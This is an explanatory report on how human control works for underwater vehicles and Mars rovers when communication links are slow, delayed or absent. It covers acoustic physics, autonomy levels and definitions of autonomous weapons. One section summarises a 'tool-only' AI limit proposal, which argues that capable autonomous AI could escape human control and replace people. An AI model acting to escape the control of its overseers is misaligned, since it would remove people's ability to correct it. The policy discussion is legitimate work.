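# Autonomy Under the Sea and in Space Where Continuous Human Control Is Impossible

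## What do continuous human control and a tool-only limit mean?

A pilot on a ship steers some uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) through a cable. Others swim free and lose radio contact when they dive, because seawater absorbs radio waves. They can still communicate by sound, but sound carries too little data for anyone on the ship to watch them work. According to Furgolle's *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, a modern vehicle's onboard processors classify an object, fix its position by sonar and send the result as a short text message.

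Perseverance, the NASA rover that has explored Mars since 2021, has nearly the reverse problem. It sends home detailed pictures, but they are old when they arrive. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to get there, and a reply takes as long again. NASA JPL, which runs the rover, calls steering it by joystick impossible in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

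People are responsible for both machines but cannot steer either one from moment to moment. Whether they have lost control depends on which kind of control is meant.

### Continuous control, supervisory control and pre-authorisation

Continuous control means that a human can watch a machine and correct it at any moment while it acts, even if the machine does the work. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has this kind of control. The learner steers, but the instructor sees the same road and can stop the car at once.

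Continuous human control does not require direct teleoperation, in which an operator commands every movement. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (2021) uses remote surgery as its example of direct control and a Mars rover to illustrate the other extreme, where the delay stops anyone from intervening in real time. Other arrangements fall between the two. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) presents a robot arm for collecting Moon rocks. The operator picks a rock by looking at it and must confirm the choice before the arm starts. The arm then approaches, grasps, carries and places the rock while the operator monitors. If the operator can also halt the arm, control is still continuous, even though the operator doesn't command each movement.

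Continuous control requires a fast link in both directions. When feedback comes late, the operator reacts to a situation that has already passed, which can make things worse. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, describes an arm that passes the forces it meets back to the operator's hand. If there is a delay, the late push on the hand makes the control loop unstable. Operators can work around the delay by moving a little, waiting to see the result and moving again. Engineers can also show the operator a computed estimate of where the machine is now, but *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024) cautions that such a display is only as reliable as the model behind it, so it won't show a rock that the model lacks.

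Supervisory control is the usual solution when continuous human control is impossible. A human sets goals and limits and checks in at intervals, and the machine acts in between. The owner of a robot lawnmower, for example, marks the edge of the lawn, starts the machine and looks out of the window now and then. Sheridan compares the arrangement to a boss and a subordinate. The boss passes down goals, constraints and plans for contingencies, and the subordinate reports progress and trouble. The idea developed through undersea work as much as through space work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people might supervise semi-autonomous machines on underwater search and recovery jobs. Sheridan also points out that supervisory control helps even when there is no delay, since a machine can sometimes catch a slipping object faster than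 a distant person can react.

Pre-authorisation is stricter. A human approves a bounded set of actions before contact ends, and the approval has to last until contact returns. Surgical consent is similar. The patient can't answer questions under anaesthetic, so the consent form names the operation and any further steps the surgeon may take. Before a 2023 revision, the wording of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons applied the same idea. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost its link, it was not to attack a target unless an authorised person had already selected it.

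Most real operations mix supervisory control and pre-authorisation. For 28 years human planners have studied the ground ahead of NASA's Mars rovers and marked waypoints for them to follow, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Over a month this is supervisory control, but within a single drive it is pre-authorisation, because no correction could arrive in time.

On 8 and 10 December 2025 Perseverance followed waypoints that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, had generated. Human planners had drawn the routes for earlier drives. Engineers ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. The rover covered 210 metres on one day and 246 on the other. In early 2026 ScienceAlert reported the drives under the headline *NASA rover drove across Mars without human control for two days* (2026). The headline is true if "control"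 means continuous control, but so it would be for every drive any Mars rover has made. It is false if "control" means supervisory control, because people checked the commands before they left Earth.

### Navigation, mission and engagement autonomy

Autonomy has the same trouble as control: one word covers several abilities, and a machine can have one of them without the others.

Navigation autonomy means that the machine chooses its own path and avoids obstacles. Martyn (2025), in *Robotic Kraken*, a survey of uncrewed vessels, distinguishes it from automation. An automated vessel runs a fixed route, while an autonomous one may leave its route temporarily, for example to avoid a collision or because it has lost communications. Perseverance has this ability, although the waypoints for its 10 December drive came from Earth. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* replays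 that drive so that planners can see why the rover took one path over the other options.

Mission autonomy means that the machine changes its tasks in response to what it finds, without new instructions. For example, a UUV surveying a pipeline might find a leak and drop the rest of the survey to map it. Furgolle uses the term more broadly, for carrying out any mission without outside help. By that definition, a cable-steered vehicle has no autonomy, a glider on a pre-planned mission has some, and a vehicle as able as a human crew has the most. The narrower sense better distinguishes machines that would otherwise look alike. Furgolle describes today's autonomous underwater vehicles as able to adapt their routes and avoid obstacles but still largely pre-programmed, so they have navigation autonomy but little mission autonomy in the narrow sense.

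Engagement autonomy concerns weapons: the machine selects and attacks a target without a human decision on that target. There is no internationally agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes. The Pentagon's, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (It may not last in that form. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.)

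That test depends on what the human does, not on how sophisticated the weapon is, so quite crude devices pass it. One is the Mark 60 Captor, a tethered anti-submarine torpedo described in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Its makers load it with the signatures of its targets. It lies dormant until something with a matching signature passes, then attacks with no human involved at that moment. The Captor plans no route and never changes its task, so it has engagement autonomy but neither of the other two kinds. A research glider can find its own way across an ocean but carries no weapon. The three kinds of autonomy are therefore not successive levels, because a system can have one without the others.

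A weapon with engagement autonomy could also be under continuous human control if it has a good communications link. The Pentagon's 2023 definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, provided they can pick and attack targets without further input.

The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the department interprets "groups". This matters for a submarine about to dive. Approving one named ship is a tight pre-authorisation, but if a commander may approve a type of formation and leave software to recognise it, the software makes much of the decision, even though the paperwork still shows a human choice.

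### Why a link fails

Links between operators and machines fail for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes the link works but carries too little data for continuous control, which needs a current picture coming back and corrections going out. A channel made for short texts can't carry the picture. The data rate depends on range and on the water. An operator who can send only a few words can still order a vehicle home, so low bandwidth rules out continuous control well before it rules out supervision.

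More bandwidth would not shorten the signal delay between Earth and Mars. On 10 December 2025 Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres a minute. Suppose a planner on Earth saw in the pictures that the rover was heading for soft sand. With Mars at its average distance, the pictures would be twelve and a half minutes old and the order to stop would take another twelve and a half to arrive, by which time the rover would have driven about 40 metres further. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives a one-way time of about twenty minutes, which would make the distance 65 metres. A spacecraft landing on Mars moves much faster than the rover, and the whole landing takes less time than the delay.

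A signal may also have no path at all. A planet blocks radio from a spacecraft behind it, and seawater is nearly as great a barrier. Furgolle writes that very low frequency radio reaches only a few tens of metres down and needs antennas kilometres long. Operators usually wait for or create a contact window, a period in which they and the machine can exchange messages. A UUV can create one by surfacing, raising a mast or releasing a buoy, though these methods suit small vehicles poorly. Operators can often predict gaps in contact, which makes it easier to decide in advance what the machine may do during them.

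An adversary can jam a control link at unpredictable times. Martyn lists jamming and spoofing (feeding a machine false signals) among the weaknesses of remotely piloted vessels, especially surface craft. In these cases, the link would work if no one interfered with it. Spoofing is in some ways worse than a lost signal, because the machine may keep receiving orders that its operators never sent.

An operator may also choose not to communicate with a vehicle even when the link works. In Navy Times' *Naval Group pitches autonomous systems as key to underwater operations* (2024), a representative of the French shipbuilder Naval Group complained that a permanent data link puts an antenna above the water, which makes the vehicle easier to detect and stops it from diving. The company had reason to stress this because it was pitching autonomous systems, but the physics is sound. UNIDIR distinguishes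 whether communication is possible from whether it is desirable. Silence hides a vehicle and gives an enemy fewer chances to jam it or take it over, but it also prevents the operator from updating its orders or checking that it still works. UNIDIR worries about a weapon that lies in wait until after the war has ended.

Grouping these cases together makes the argument from physics look stronger than it is. Limited bandwidth, delay and blocked paths come from water and distance, and they affect oceanographers as much as navies. Jamming and chosen silence come from conflict. A navy that could raise a mast to communicate may have excellent reasons not to, but it can't claim that communication was physically impossible.

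### Tool-only limits

A tool-only limit is a proposed rule that would allow AI that people direct and can control, but bar systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Aguirre (2023), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for such a limit in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he rewrote in 2025. He fears that systems with all three properties would escape human control and end up replacing people, and he thinks tools could deliver nearly all the benefits. He proposes tracking the computing power that AI uses, capping it by law, holding developers strictly liable, and setting safety standards that rise with a system's capability.

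Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* sets two requirements for control. Humans should be closely involved in what a system does and should not hand it the key decisions. Where a system does act by itself, there should be guarantees that limit its scope of action, ideally with a number for the chance of failure. A submarine or spacecraft that nobody can reach for a week is hard to reconcile with the first requirement, but the second comes close to describing pre-authorisation.

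Physics would force an exception to a tool-only limit only if no better link or more cautious mission plan could keep people sufficiently in control, and if the limit would otherwise cover these machines. An exception here means a clause that frees a named class of machines from the rule. A rover that nobody can steer from Earth may still be a tool in Aguirre's sense, in which case the limit would not cover it.

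## How much can an operator say to a submerged vehicle?

An operator can send a short order to a submerged UUV ten kilometres away, and it will arrive in about seven seconds. The operator can't watch live video from the vehicle unless a cable connects them. Sound is the only signal that travels far through seawater, and it is slow and carries very little data.

### Why radio fails

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. Its dissolved salt consists of charged particles, or ions, that are free to move. When a radio wave enters the sea, its electric field pushes the ions back and forth. The ions collide with water molecules and warm them, which takes energy from the wave.

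Every metre of water removes the same fraction of whatever strength is left. Engineers express the loss as a skin depth, δ, the distance over which the field weakens to about 37% of its strength:

δ = √(2/(ωμσ))

Here σ is the conductivity of the water, typically 4 siemens per metre (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*). The magnetic permeability μ is almost the same in seawater as in empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, and ω is 2π times the frequency of the wave.

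At 20 kilohertz (kHz), ω is about 126,000 per second, so ωμσ is 0.63 and the skin depth is √(2/0.63), or about 1.8 metres. Ten metres down, the field has about 1/280 of the strength it had just under the surface, and twenty metres down it has about 1/76,000. At 76 hertz (Hz), a frequency the US Navy once used to signal to its submarines, the skin depth is about 29 metres, and 3% of the field survives to a depth of 100 metres. Everyday radio fades much faster. *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (Saeed, Celik and colleagues, 2018) gives a loss of 169 decibels per metre of seawater for the 2.4 gigahertz band that Wi-Fi uses, so each metre cuts the signal's power by a factor of nearly 10¹⁷.

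Low-frequency radio waves penetrate seawater, but transmitting them takes huge antennas. An antenna radiates poorly if it is much shorter than the wavelength, which is 15 kilometres at 20 kHz and about 3,900 kilometres at 76 Hz. The antennas therefore have to be kilometres long or even, by Furgolle's account, thousands of kilometres long. No vehicle can carry one, so these frequencies carry messages only from shore to submarine.

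Low frequencies also carry little data. The data rate depends on bandwidth, the range of frequencies a signal occupies, and a transmitter working at 76 Hz can't spread its signal over thousands of hertz. Omeke and colleagues give rates of bits per minute for extremely low frequencies (3 to 30 Hz). At ten bits a minute, a 32-byte order would take 26 minutes. These waves travel long distances between the Earth's surface and the upper atmosphere, then pass down into the water at the far end. Omeke and colleagues also write that the waves can travel through seawater for thousands of kilometres, but that can't be literally right, because the skin depth is only about 145 metres even at 3 Hz.

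Some reported underwater radio links appear to perform much better than this. Saeed and colleagues list trials that carried 500 kilobits per second (kbit/s) over 90 metres and 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) over 100 metres. In practice, such rates need frequencies of hundreds of kilohertz or more. The skin depth in seawater at those frequencies is half a metre or less, so a signal that crossed 90 metres of it directly would be too weak to detect. The signal probably travelled up to the surface, through the air and back down, which works only if both antennas are shallow.

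### Sound, and the trade between range and data rate

Sound fades far more slowly in seawater than radio does. *Underwater acoustic communications*, a review by Li, Chitre and Stojanovic (2025), explains that sound can cross tens or even hundreds of kilometres of sea. Nearly all wireless links to submerged vehicles therefore use acoustic modems, which send data as sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than radio in air.

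Water absorbs high-frequency sound faster than low-frequency sound, so only low frequencies travel far. But ships and waves make a lot of low-frequency noise, which drowns out weak signals at the lowest frequencies. A modem has to use the band between these two limits, and that band narrows with distance. Li and colleagues estimate that a 10-kilometre link has about 10 kHz of usable bandwidth and a 100-kilometre link only about 1 kHz. Simple, robust modems send less than one bit per second per hertz of bandwidth. More complex ones send more than one, but they need more processing and a steadier channel.

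The channel is rarely steady. Some of the sound goes straight to the receiver, and some bounces off the surface or the seabed and arrives later. In shallow water, echoes can keep arriving for more than 100 milliseconds, according to Omeke and colleagues. If a modem sends a thousand symbols a second, the receiver has to pick each one out from the echoes of the hundred before it. A receiver can estimate the echoes and subtract them, but the sea surface keeps moving, so the estimate may be out of date in about a tenth of a second.

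Echoes are worst when sound travels horizontally. A vehicle directly below its ship has a much cleaner link, and Li and colleagues note that engineers have sent video up through deep water over such links.

Motion causes another distortion, the Doppler shift. If a vehicle approaches the receiver at 1.5 metres per second, a thousandth of the speed of sound in water, every tone arrives 0.1% higher and every message 0.1% shorter. A 10 kHz tone shifts by 10 Hz, and a one-second message ends a millisecond early, the length of one symbol at a thousand symbols a second. The same motion would cause a proportional shift 200,000 times smaller in a radio signal.

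Local noise, such as snapping shrimp in warm water and cracking ice near the poles, can also interfere with the signal. A modem can lose its link well within its normal range, because sound bends as it passes between layers of different temperature or saltiness, which can leave shadow zones that the signal doesn't reach. Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs* lists these zones, along with clouds of bubbles near the surface, as a common cause of dropouts. An operator who loses contact may therefore not know whether the vehicle is in trouble or only in a shadow zone.

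*State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (Xu, Irigoien and Alouini, 2024) gives rule-of-thumb data rates of up to 100 kbit/s within 1 kilometre, about 20 kbit/s from 1 to 5 kilometres, about 10 kbit/s from 5 to 100 kilometres, and 1 kbit/s or less beyond that. The 10 kbit/s figure seems high for distances near 100 kilometres, since Hydro International gives a few hundred bits per second as typical over tens of kilometres.

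Individual results vary a good deal. At the short end, *Design and Performance Evaluation of SEANet* (2024) lists the specifications of commercial modems, including one with a maximum range of 300 metres. *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Girdhar, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives the peak rate of the acoustic link in its reef-exploration system. The figure for ten kilometres comes from sea trials of the modem in *The Design and Data Analysis of an Underwater Seismic Wave System*. *Mean-Field-Type Game Theory with Rosenblatt Noise* (2025) mentions the longest link, which ran from southern California to Hawaii in a trial reported in 2001. Its receiver had to combine the signals from 20 underwater microphones.

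| Range | Data rate | Time to send a 100-kilobyte image | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 62.5 kbit/s | 13 seconds | Highest rate listed for a commercial modem (*Design and Performance Evaluation of SEANet*) |
| 1 km | 10 kbit/s | 80 seconds | Peak rate of a research system (Girdhar and colleagues) |
| 3 km | 60 kbit/s | 13 seconds | Demonstration (Saeed and colleagues) |
| 10 km | 6 kbit/s | 2 minutes 13 seconds | Sea trials (*The Design and Data Analysis of an Underwater Seismic Wave System*) |
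| 13 km | 8 kbit/s | 1 minute 40 seconds | System built in 1996 (Saeed and colleagues) |
| Tens of km | A few hundred bit/s | 44 minutes at 300 bit/s | Typical rate (Hydro International) |
| 3,250 km | 37.5 bit/s | Almost 6 hours | Trial reported in 2001 (*Mean-Field-Type Game Theory with Rosenblatt Noise*) |

The rates fall unevenly because the equipment and the water differ from row to row. The 60 kbit/s demonstration, for example, packed five bits into every symbol, which requires an unusually good channel. The rates in the middle rows have changed little. Engineers reached 8 kbit/s over 13 kilometres in 1996, and a compact modem described almost thirty years later reached 6 kbit/s over ten. Better electronics have made modems smaller and more reliable, but they haven't widened the usable band between the noise and the absorption.

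### One exchange at ten kilometres

A message takes 6.7 seconds to travel between a ship and a vehicle ten kilometres away, so an operator waits over 13 seconds for an answer even if the vehicle replies at once. That is about a hundredth of the average round-trip signal time to Mars. Underwater gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, travel at half a metre per second or less, so one would cover at most about seven metres during the wait. If delay were the only problem, a pilot could probably work around it by moving the vehicle a little and then waiting.

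The picture is harder to send. A 100-kilobyte sonar image contains 800,000 bits, which would take over 13 minutes to send at 1 kbit/s, a cautious rate for this distance. The glider could move 400 metres in that time. The modem from the seismic project adapts its rate to conditions, between 320 bit/s and 6 kbit/s, so it might take anywhere from about two to 42 minutes to send the same image.

Live video is impractical. *Self-Supervised Compression and Artifact Correction for Streaming Underwater Imaging Sonar* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sonar camera that needs at least 10.7 Mbit/s after ordinary compression. At 6 kbit/s, each second of its video would take about half an hour to send.

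Commands to a submerged vehicle can be very short. *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (Rahmati, Arjula and Pompili, 2019) describes a small vehicle fitted with an acoustic modem and steered by 32-byte messages, each with room for a command, a distance, a turning angle and a change of depth. At 1 kbit/s, such a message takes about a quarter of a second to send. The operator can therefore say quite a lot to the vehicle, but can't easily see enough to know what to say. Girdhar and colleagues make the same point about exploring the seabed, where a narrow channel can carry a scientist's commands but not the view of the scene needed to choose them.

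### Sending less

Compressing images before sending them can help. Qian and colleagues trained a neural network to compress sonar video to 0.0118 bits per pixel or less, cutting the data by more than 80%, and used it for months to count salmon in three rivers. At 0.0118 bits per pixel, a 1,280 by 800 pixel frame takes up about 12,000 bits, which a 1 kbit/s link could carry in 12 seconds. Video at fifteen frames a second would still need about 180 kbit/s, some thirty times the rate the seismic project's modem achieved over ten kilometres.

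The savings would probably be smaller on a moving vehicle. The salmon cameras were fixed in place, so the system could send the unchanging background once a week and otherwise transmit only what moved, whereas a UUV on a survey sees a new stretch of seabed in every frame. The salmon cameras also sent their video by satellite, not by sound.

*AquaScope* (2025) describes a system that lets divers exchange photographs by sound, using ordinary mobile devices. It converts each image into a short string of codes, and a generative model at the other end rebuilds the picture, filling in any parts corrupted in transmission. This works well enough for holiday photographs, but it is less suitable for an operator deciding whether a shape on the seabed is a mine or a rock, because the model may have invented the detail on which the decision depends.

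Another remedy is for the robot to send a summary of what it sees instead of all its images. The robot that Girdhar and colleagues built sorts what its cameras see into types of terrain, without being taught the types beforehand. It then sends a map in which the value of each pixel gives the terrain type of one patch of seabed. The scientist can ask for a sample image of any type, decide which types are interesting and send the robot back for more. The team can change a few settings to make the map coarser or finer to suit the link. They tested the system in a tank and on simulated missions over a ten-by-ten-metre patch of real coral reef, which are some way from open-ocean conditions.

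The vehicle that Rahmati and colleagues tested in New Jersey's rivers and lakes sends even less. The vehicle and the control centre both predict where the vehicle should be and what it should be measuring. As long as the predictions hold, the vehicle sends only an occasional check-point message. When something unexpected happens, it sends a priority message with 30 bytes of data. If the matter can wait, the vehicle keeps to its planned route until the operator replies. If it can't, the vehicle picks a new route itself and follows that until an order arrives.

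The short text reports of targets that Furgolle describes work the same way. Sending perhaps 32 bytes instead of a 100-kilobyte image reduces the data by a factor of more than 3,000. But the operator then depends on the vehicle's software to select what to report. If the software fails to detect something, the operator gets the same reassuring check-point message as when there was nothing to detect.

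*A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a submerged vehicle has to do its planning and control on board because acoustic links are slow. This is clearly true for avoiding a rock, but less obvious for decisions that can wait 13 seconds and fit into 32 bytes.

### Ways round the water

A cable completely solves the problem of exchanging data with the vehicle. According to Xu and colleagues, it also supplies power and lets the pilot respond at once to what the cameras show. But the vehicle can go no farther from the ship than the cable reaches, and the cable can tangle. A listener could pick up only the noise of the vehicle's machinery, but the ship overhead is in plain view.

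A thin optical fibre gives a vehicle more freedom to move while keeping it connected to its operator. Girdhar and colleagues describe Nereid Under Ice, a vehicle for exploring beneath Arctic ice, where drifting floes make it hard for a ship to hold its position. The fibre unspools from both the ship and the vehicle as they move apart. Because it can snap, the designers made sure that the vehicle can return to open water by itself. Even a vehicle under continuous human control needs some navigation autonomy in case its cable breaks.

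A vehicle without a cable needs an antenna in the air to communicate quickly. One satellite uplink that Qian and colleagues measured at a river site averaged 16.1 Mbit/s, more than 2,600 times the rate in the ten-kilometre sea trials. With satellites, range also hardly matters. The vehicle can surface, raise a mast or release a buoy. It can also tow an antenna at shallow depth, but under even a few metres of water that antenna will receive only low frequencies, which carry little data.

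Surfacing works well for slow jobs. Gliders swim up and down in a sawtooth pattern for weeks or months, occasionally surfacing to send measurements to a satellite and collect new instructions. Girdhar and colleagues consider this suitable only for studying something simple that changes slowly. A plume of pollution, for example, may have drifted away by the time new instructions arrive.

All of these methods reduce stealth somewhat, since a mast or hull at the surface can show up on radar and a radio transmission can reveal where it came from. A buoy lets the vehicle stay deeper but leaves a marker above it. Xu and colleagues describe surface buoys as highly visible, with lights, flags and radar reflectors. These features help ships avoid the buoys, and a navy would leave them off.

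A relay lets the vehicle communicate without surfacing. The reef explorers use a robot boat that tries to stay directly above the submerged vehicle, where the acoustic link works best. The boat exchanges data with the vehicle by sound, at up to 10 kbit/s over a kilometre, and with the scientists by fast radio. For anyone trying to hide, this is hardly better than surfacing, since the boat reveals roughly where the vehicle is.

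Relays can also sit on the seabed. Li and colleagues calculate that splitting a 100-kilometre link into ten hops raises its bandwidth from about 1 kHz to about 10 kHz. The delay does not shrink, because sound still takes 67 seconds to travel 100 kilometres. Seabed relays leave nothing visible at the surface, but each one makes noise when it transmits.

Power is the main difficulty. According to Omeke and colleagues, a modem draws 10 to 100 watts while sending and a compact sensor's battery holds 10 to 100 watt-hours, which allows between six minutes and ten hours of transmission. Ships that cost $20,000 to $50,000 a day also have to lay the nodes in advance. A navy might do that off its own coast, but would find it much harder off another country's.

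A docking station avoids the battery problem if a cable connects it to shore. The vehicle drives in, recharges, uploads its data and receives new orders without surfacing. In late 2024, Xu and colleagues knew of no commercial docking station, only designs such as a magnetic base and a cage with a flared entrance.

Light can carry data much faster than sound underwater, but only over short distances. Blue-green light penetrates seawater best, and Xu and colleagues describe a commercial optical modem that sends up to 10 Mbit/s over 50 metres. It could transfer a gigabyte in 13 minutes, ten thousand times as much as a 1 kbit/s acoustic link could send in the same time. *108 m Underwater Wireless Optical Communication Using a 490 nm Blue VECSEL* reports a best distance of 108 metres, but Omeke and colleagues expect only 10 to 20 metres in typical ocean water, and in murky coastal water the beam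 may fade within centimetres. Light is therefore useful for unloading data to a dock or a passing vehicle. It is also hard to intercept, since an eavesdropper would have to be almost as close as the intended receiver.

A submerged vehicle could also send data by light instead of raising an antenna mast above the water. *End-to-End Optical Propagation Modeling for Water-to-Air Channels* (2026) models a beam that travels up through the waves to a drone. The vehicle would have to be shallow, and the drone would have to know where to hover.

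### Impossible or unwanted?

UNIDIR distinguishes between communication that is impossible and communication that is unwanted, and which of these applies depends on the message. No modem can carry live video over ten kilometres underwater, even if no enemy is listening. A 32-byte order crosses the same distance in seconds, so if a navy doesn't send one, it has usually chosen not to.

A submerged vehicle may have good reason to stay silent, because anyone nearby can hear its acoustic modem. Engineers can disguise the sound, but only by sending even less data. *The Long-Range Biomimetic Covert Communication Method Mimicking Large Whale* proposes hiding data in imitation whale calls, and its simulations compared methods at roughly 12 to 15 bit/s. At that rate, a 32-byte report would take about 20 seconds, which is bearable, but a 100-kilobyte image would take most of a day.

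UNIDIR sees the silence of armed UUVs as their central paradox, because it is both what makes them most useful to a navy and the greatest cause for concern. In 2015 the institute expected better technology to ease some of these difficulties, but not for vehicles that lie in wait for long periods or track a target over great distances.

However, a vehicle can stay silent and still receive messages, because listening doesn't reveal it. A ship or shore station can send it an order to stop, and only the sender reveals itself. The operator wouldn't know whether the order had arrived, which is a drawback, but a few bytes would be enough to tell the weapon that UNIDIR imagines, still lying in wait after a war, that the war has ended. Its designers would have to give it a receiver, and its owners would have to keep a transmitter within range.

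## When do distance and lost signals deny control of a spacecraft?

Radio travels through empty space far more easily than through seawater, so a spacecraft can have a clear link to Earth. It can still be impossible to steer from there, because signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and arrive late over long distances.

| Where the spacecraft is | Distance from the operator | Signal delay (one way) | Round trip |
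|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, 550 km up | 550 km overhead, 2,700 km at the horizon | 2 to 9 milliseconds | 4 to 18 milliseconds |
| Geostationary orbit | 35,800 km | 0.12 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Voyager 1 | 25.9 billion km | 24 hours | 48 hours |

Voyager 1, launched by NASA in 1977, is the most distant spacecraft. On 18 November 2026 it became the first to reach one light-day from Earth (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). At that distance, an engineer who sends a command on Monday morning learns on Wednesday morning whether it worked. The team celebrated the milestone while dealing with a fault in the probe's communications (Gohd, 2026, *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day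 distance milestone*).

In low Earth orbit the delay is much shorter than a person's reaction time, so operators can ignore it. A link through a geostationary satellite has a round-trip delay of about half a second, because each command and each returning picture must travel up to the satellite and back down. US Air Force crews in Nevada flew Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan through such links for years, though crews near the runway usually handled take-off and landing. The Moon is close to the limit of what a patient driver can manage. In 1973 Soviet operators on Earth used television pictures to steer the Lunokhod 2 rover across 39 kilometres of the lunar surface.

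Mars is beyond that limit. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) gives the rover's top speed as 4.2 centimetres a second, a little under 0.1 miles per hour. At 0.1 mph, or 2.7 metres a minute, a rover drives about 107 metres during a 40-minute signal round trip before a correction can reach it. Even with Mars at its closest, it would cover 16 metres. The December drive gave shorter distances because its average speed was lower.

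Operators could still move the rover a short distance, stop it and wait. Planners are willing to direct it by hand for up to 30 metres from its last stop, which takes about 12 minutes. With a 25-minute signal round trip for each move, four hours of driving time would allow six moves, or 180 metres a day. That is close to what the rover manages by itself on good ground, but it would require planning to take no time and the link to be always open.

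### When no signal gets through

The link to Mars is open only for short periods. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) compares the rover's situation to driving alone through a desert with at most one phone call a day. The rover generally has to stand still to communicate with Earth or with the orbiters that relay its data, so each contact takes time away from driving. Rankin and colleagues describe a month in spring 2022 when the team wanted to cover ground quickly and often cancelled the midday contact to drive longer.

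The planners also work only five days a week, so Friday's plan has to last for three Martian days. A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the two drift in and out of step. When they are badly out of step, the results of one drive arrive too late for people to use in planning the next. The team found a way to extend the previous day's plan without knowing where the rover had stopped. In one three-day run, the rover drove 699.9 metres under plans that people had written without seeing the previous day's results. Distance causes the signal delay, but staffing and a preference for speed account for a good part of the time the rover spends without up-to-date human direction.

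About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disturbs radio signals, which engineers call solar conjunction. A garbled command can be worse than none, so NASA holds off sending commands during this time. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* describes one such period, when the rover stood still for about a month after its drives of December 2025. NASA parked the rover, though it could have sent a long plan beforehand and let the rover carry on.

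Satellites near Earth also lose contact, because they pass out of view of ground stations. A satellite 550 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and is in view of a single station for at most 12 of them. An operator with enough money can close the gap with more ground stations, relay satellites in higher orbits or laser links between satellites.

An adversary can also interrupt control by jamming the radio link. A jammer can aim a strong signal at the satellite to drown out commands, or at the ground station to drown out the satellite's replies. A jammer on the ground can reach a satellite in low orbit only while the satellite is above its horizon, so one site can't block commands for a whole orbit. But if the operator has only one ground station, a jammer near it can disrupt every contact.

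Delay therefore rules out steering a machine on Mars, but not one in Earth orbit. Near Earth, the obstacles to continuous control are gaps in coverage, adversaries and the number of satellites, since one company may have thousands of them and a limited number of operators.

### How Perseverance drives itself

The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, takes over after planners and scientists have drawn a route on pictures taken from orbit, in which one pixel covers 30 to 60 centimetres of ground. For the fast drive of 2022, they chose a 4.8-kilometre route around a field of sand ripples instead of the direct 2.4-kilometre line across it. They did so because they expected AutoNav to cover 200 to 250 metres a day on the long route, but less than 50 on many days of the short one.

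Next they mark keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter, and keep-in zones, which it must not leave. AutoNav needs these because it measures only the shape of the terrain. It can detect a boulder or a steep slope, but it cannot detect that a smooth patch of sand is too soft to drive on. Planners also mark off objects that the rover might damage, such as sample tubes it has left on the ground.

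The rover's drivers set waypoints no more than about 120 metres apart. They usually direct the first stretch themselves, using pictures from the rover's last stop, and switch on AutoNav, its self-driving software, for the rest.

From there the rover's mast cameras take a pair of pictures roughly every metre. A computer works out the distance to each point from the difference between the two pictures, as people do with two eyes, and builds a height map of the ground ahead. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), the software then generates about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and the roughness of the ground. It checks only the best few for collisions, because checking all 1,700 would take too much computation. The rover starts along the best safe path and repeats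 the cycle.

At top speed the rover would cross those six metres in under two and a half minutes. A signal from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach it, so no one on Earth could choose between the paths in time.

Earlier rovers carried out the steps one after another and stood still while they computed. *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026) notes that Perseverance carries them out in parallel. JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* gives the resulting speed as up to 120 metres an hour, compared with about 20 for its predecessor, Curiosity. Because its processor has to withstand radiation, Perseverance has modest computing capacity, which IEEE Spectrum likens to that of an Apple desktop from the late 1990s.

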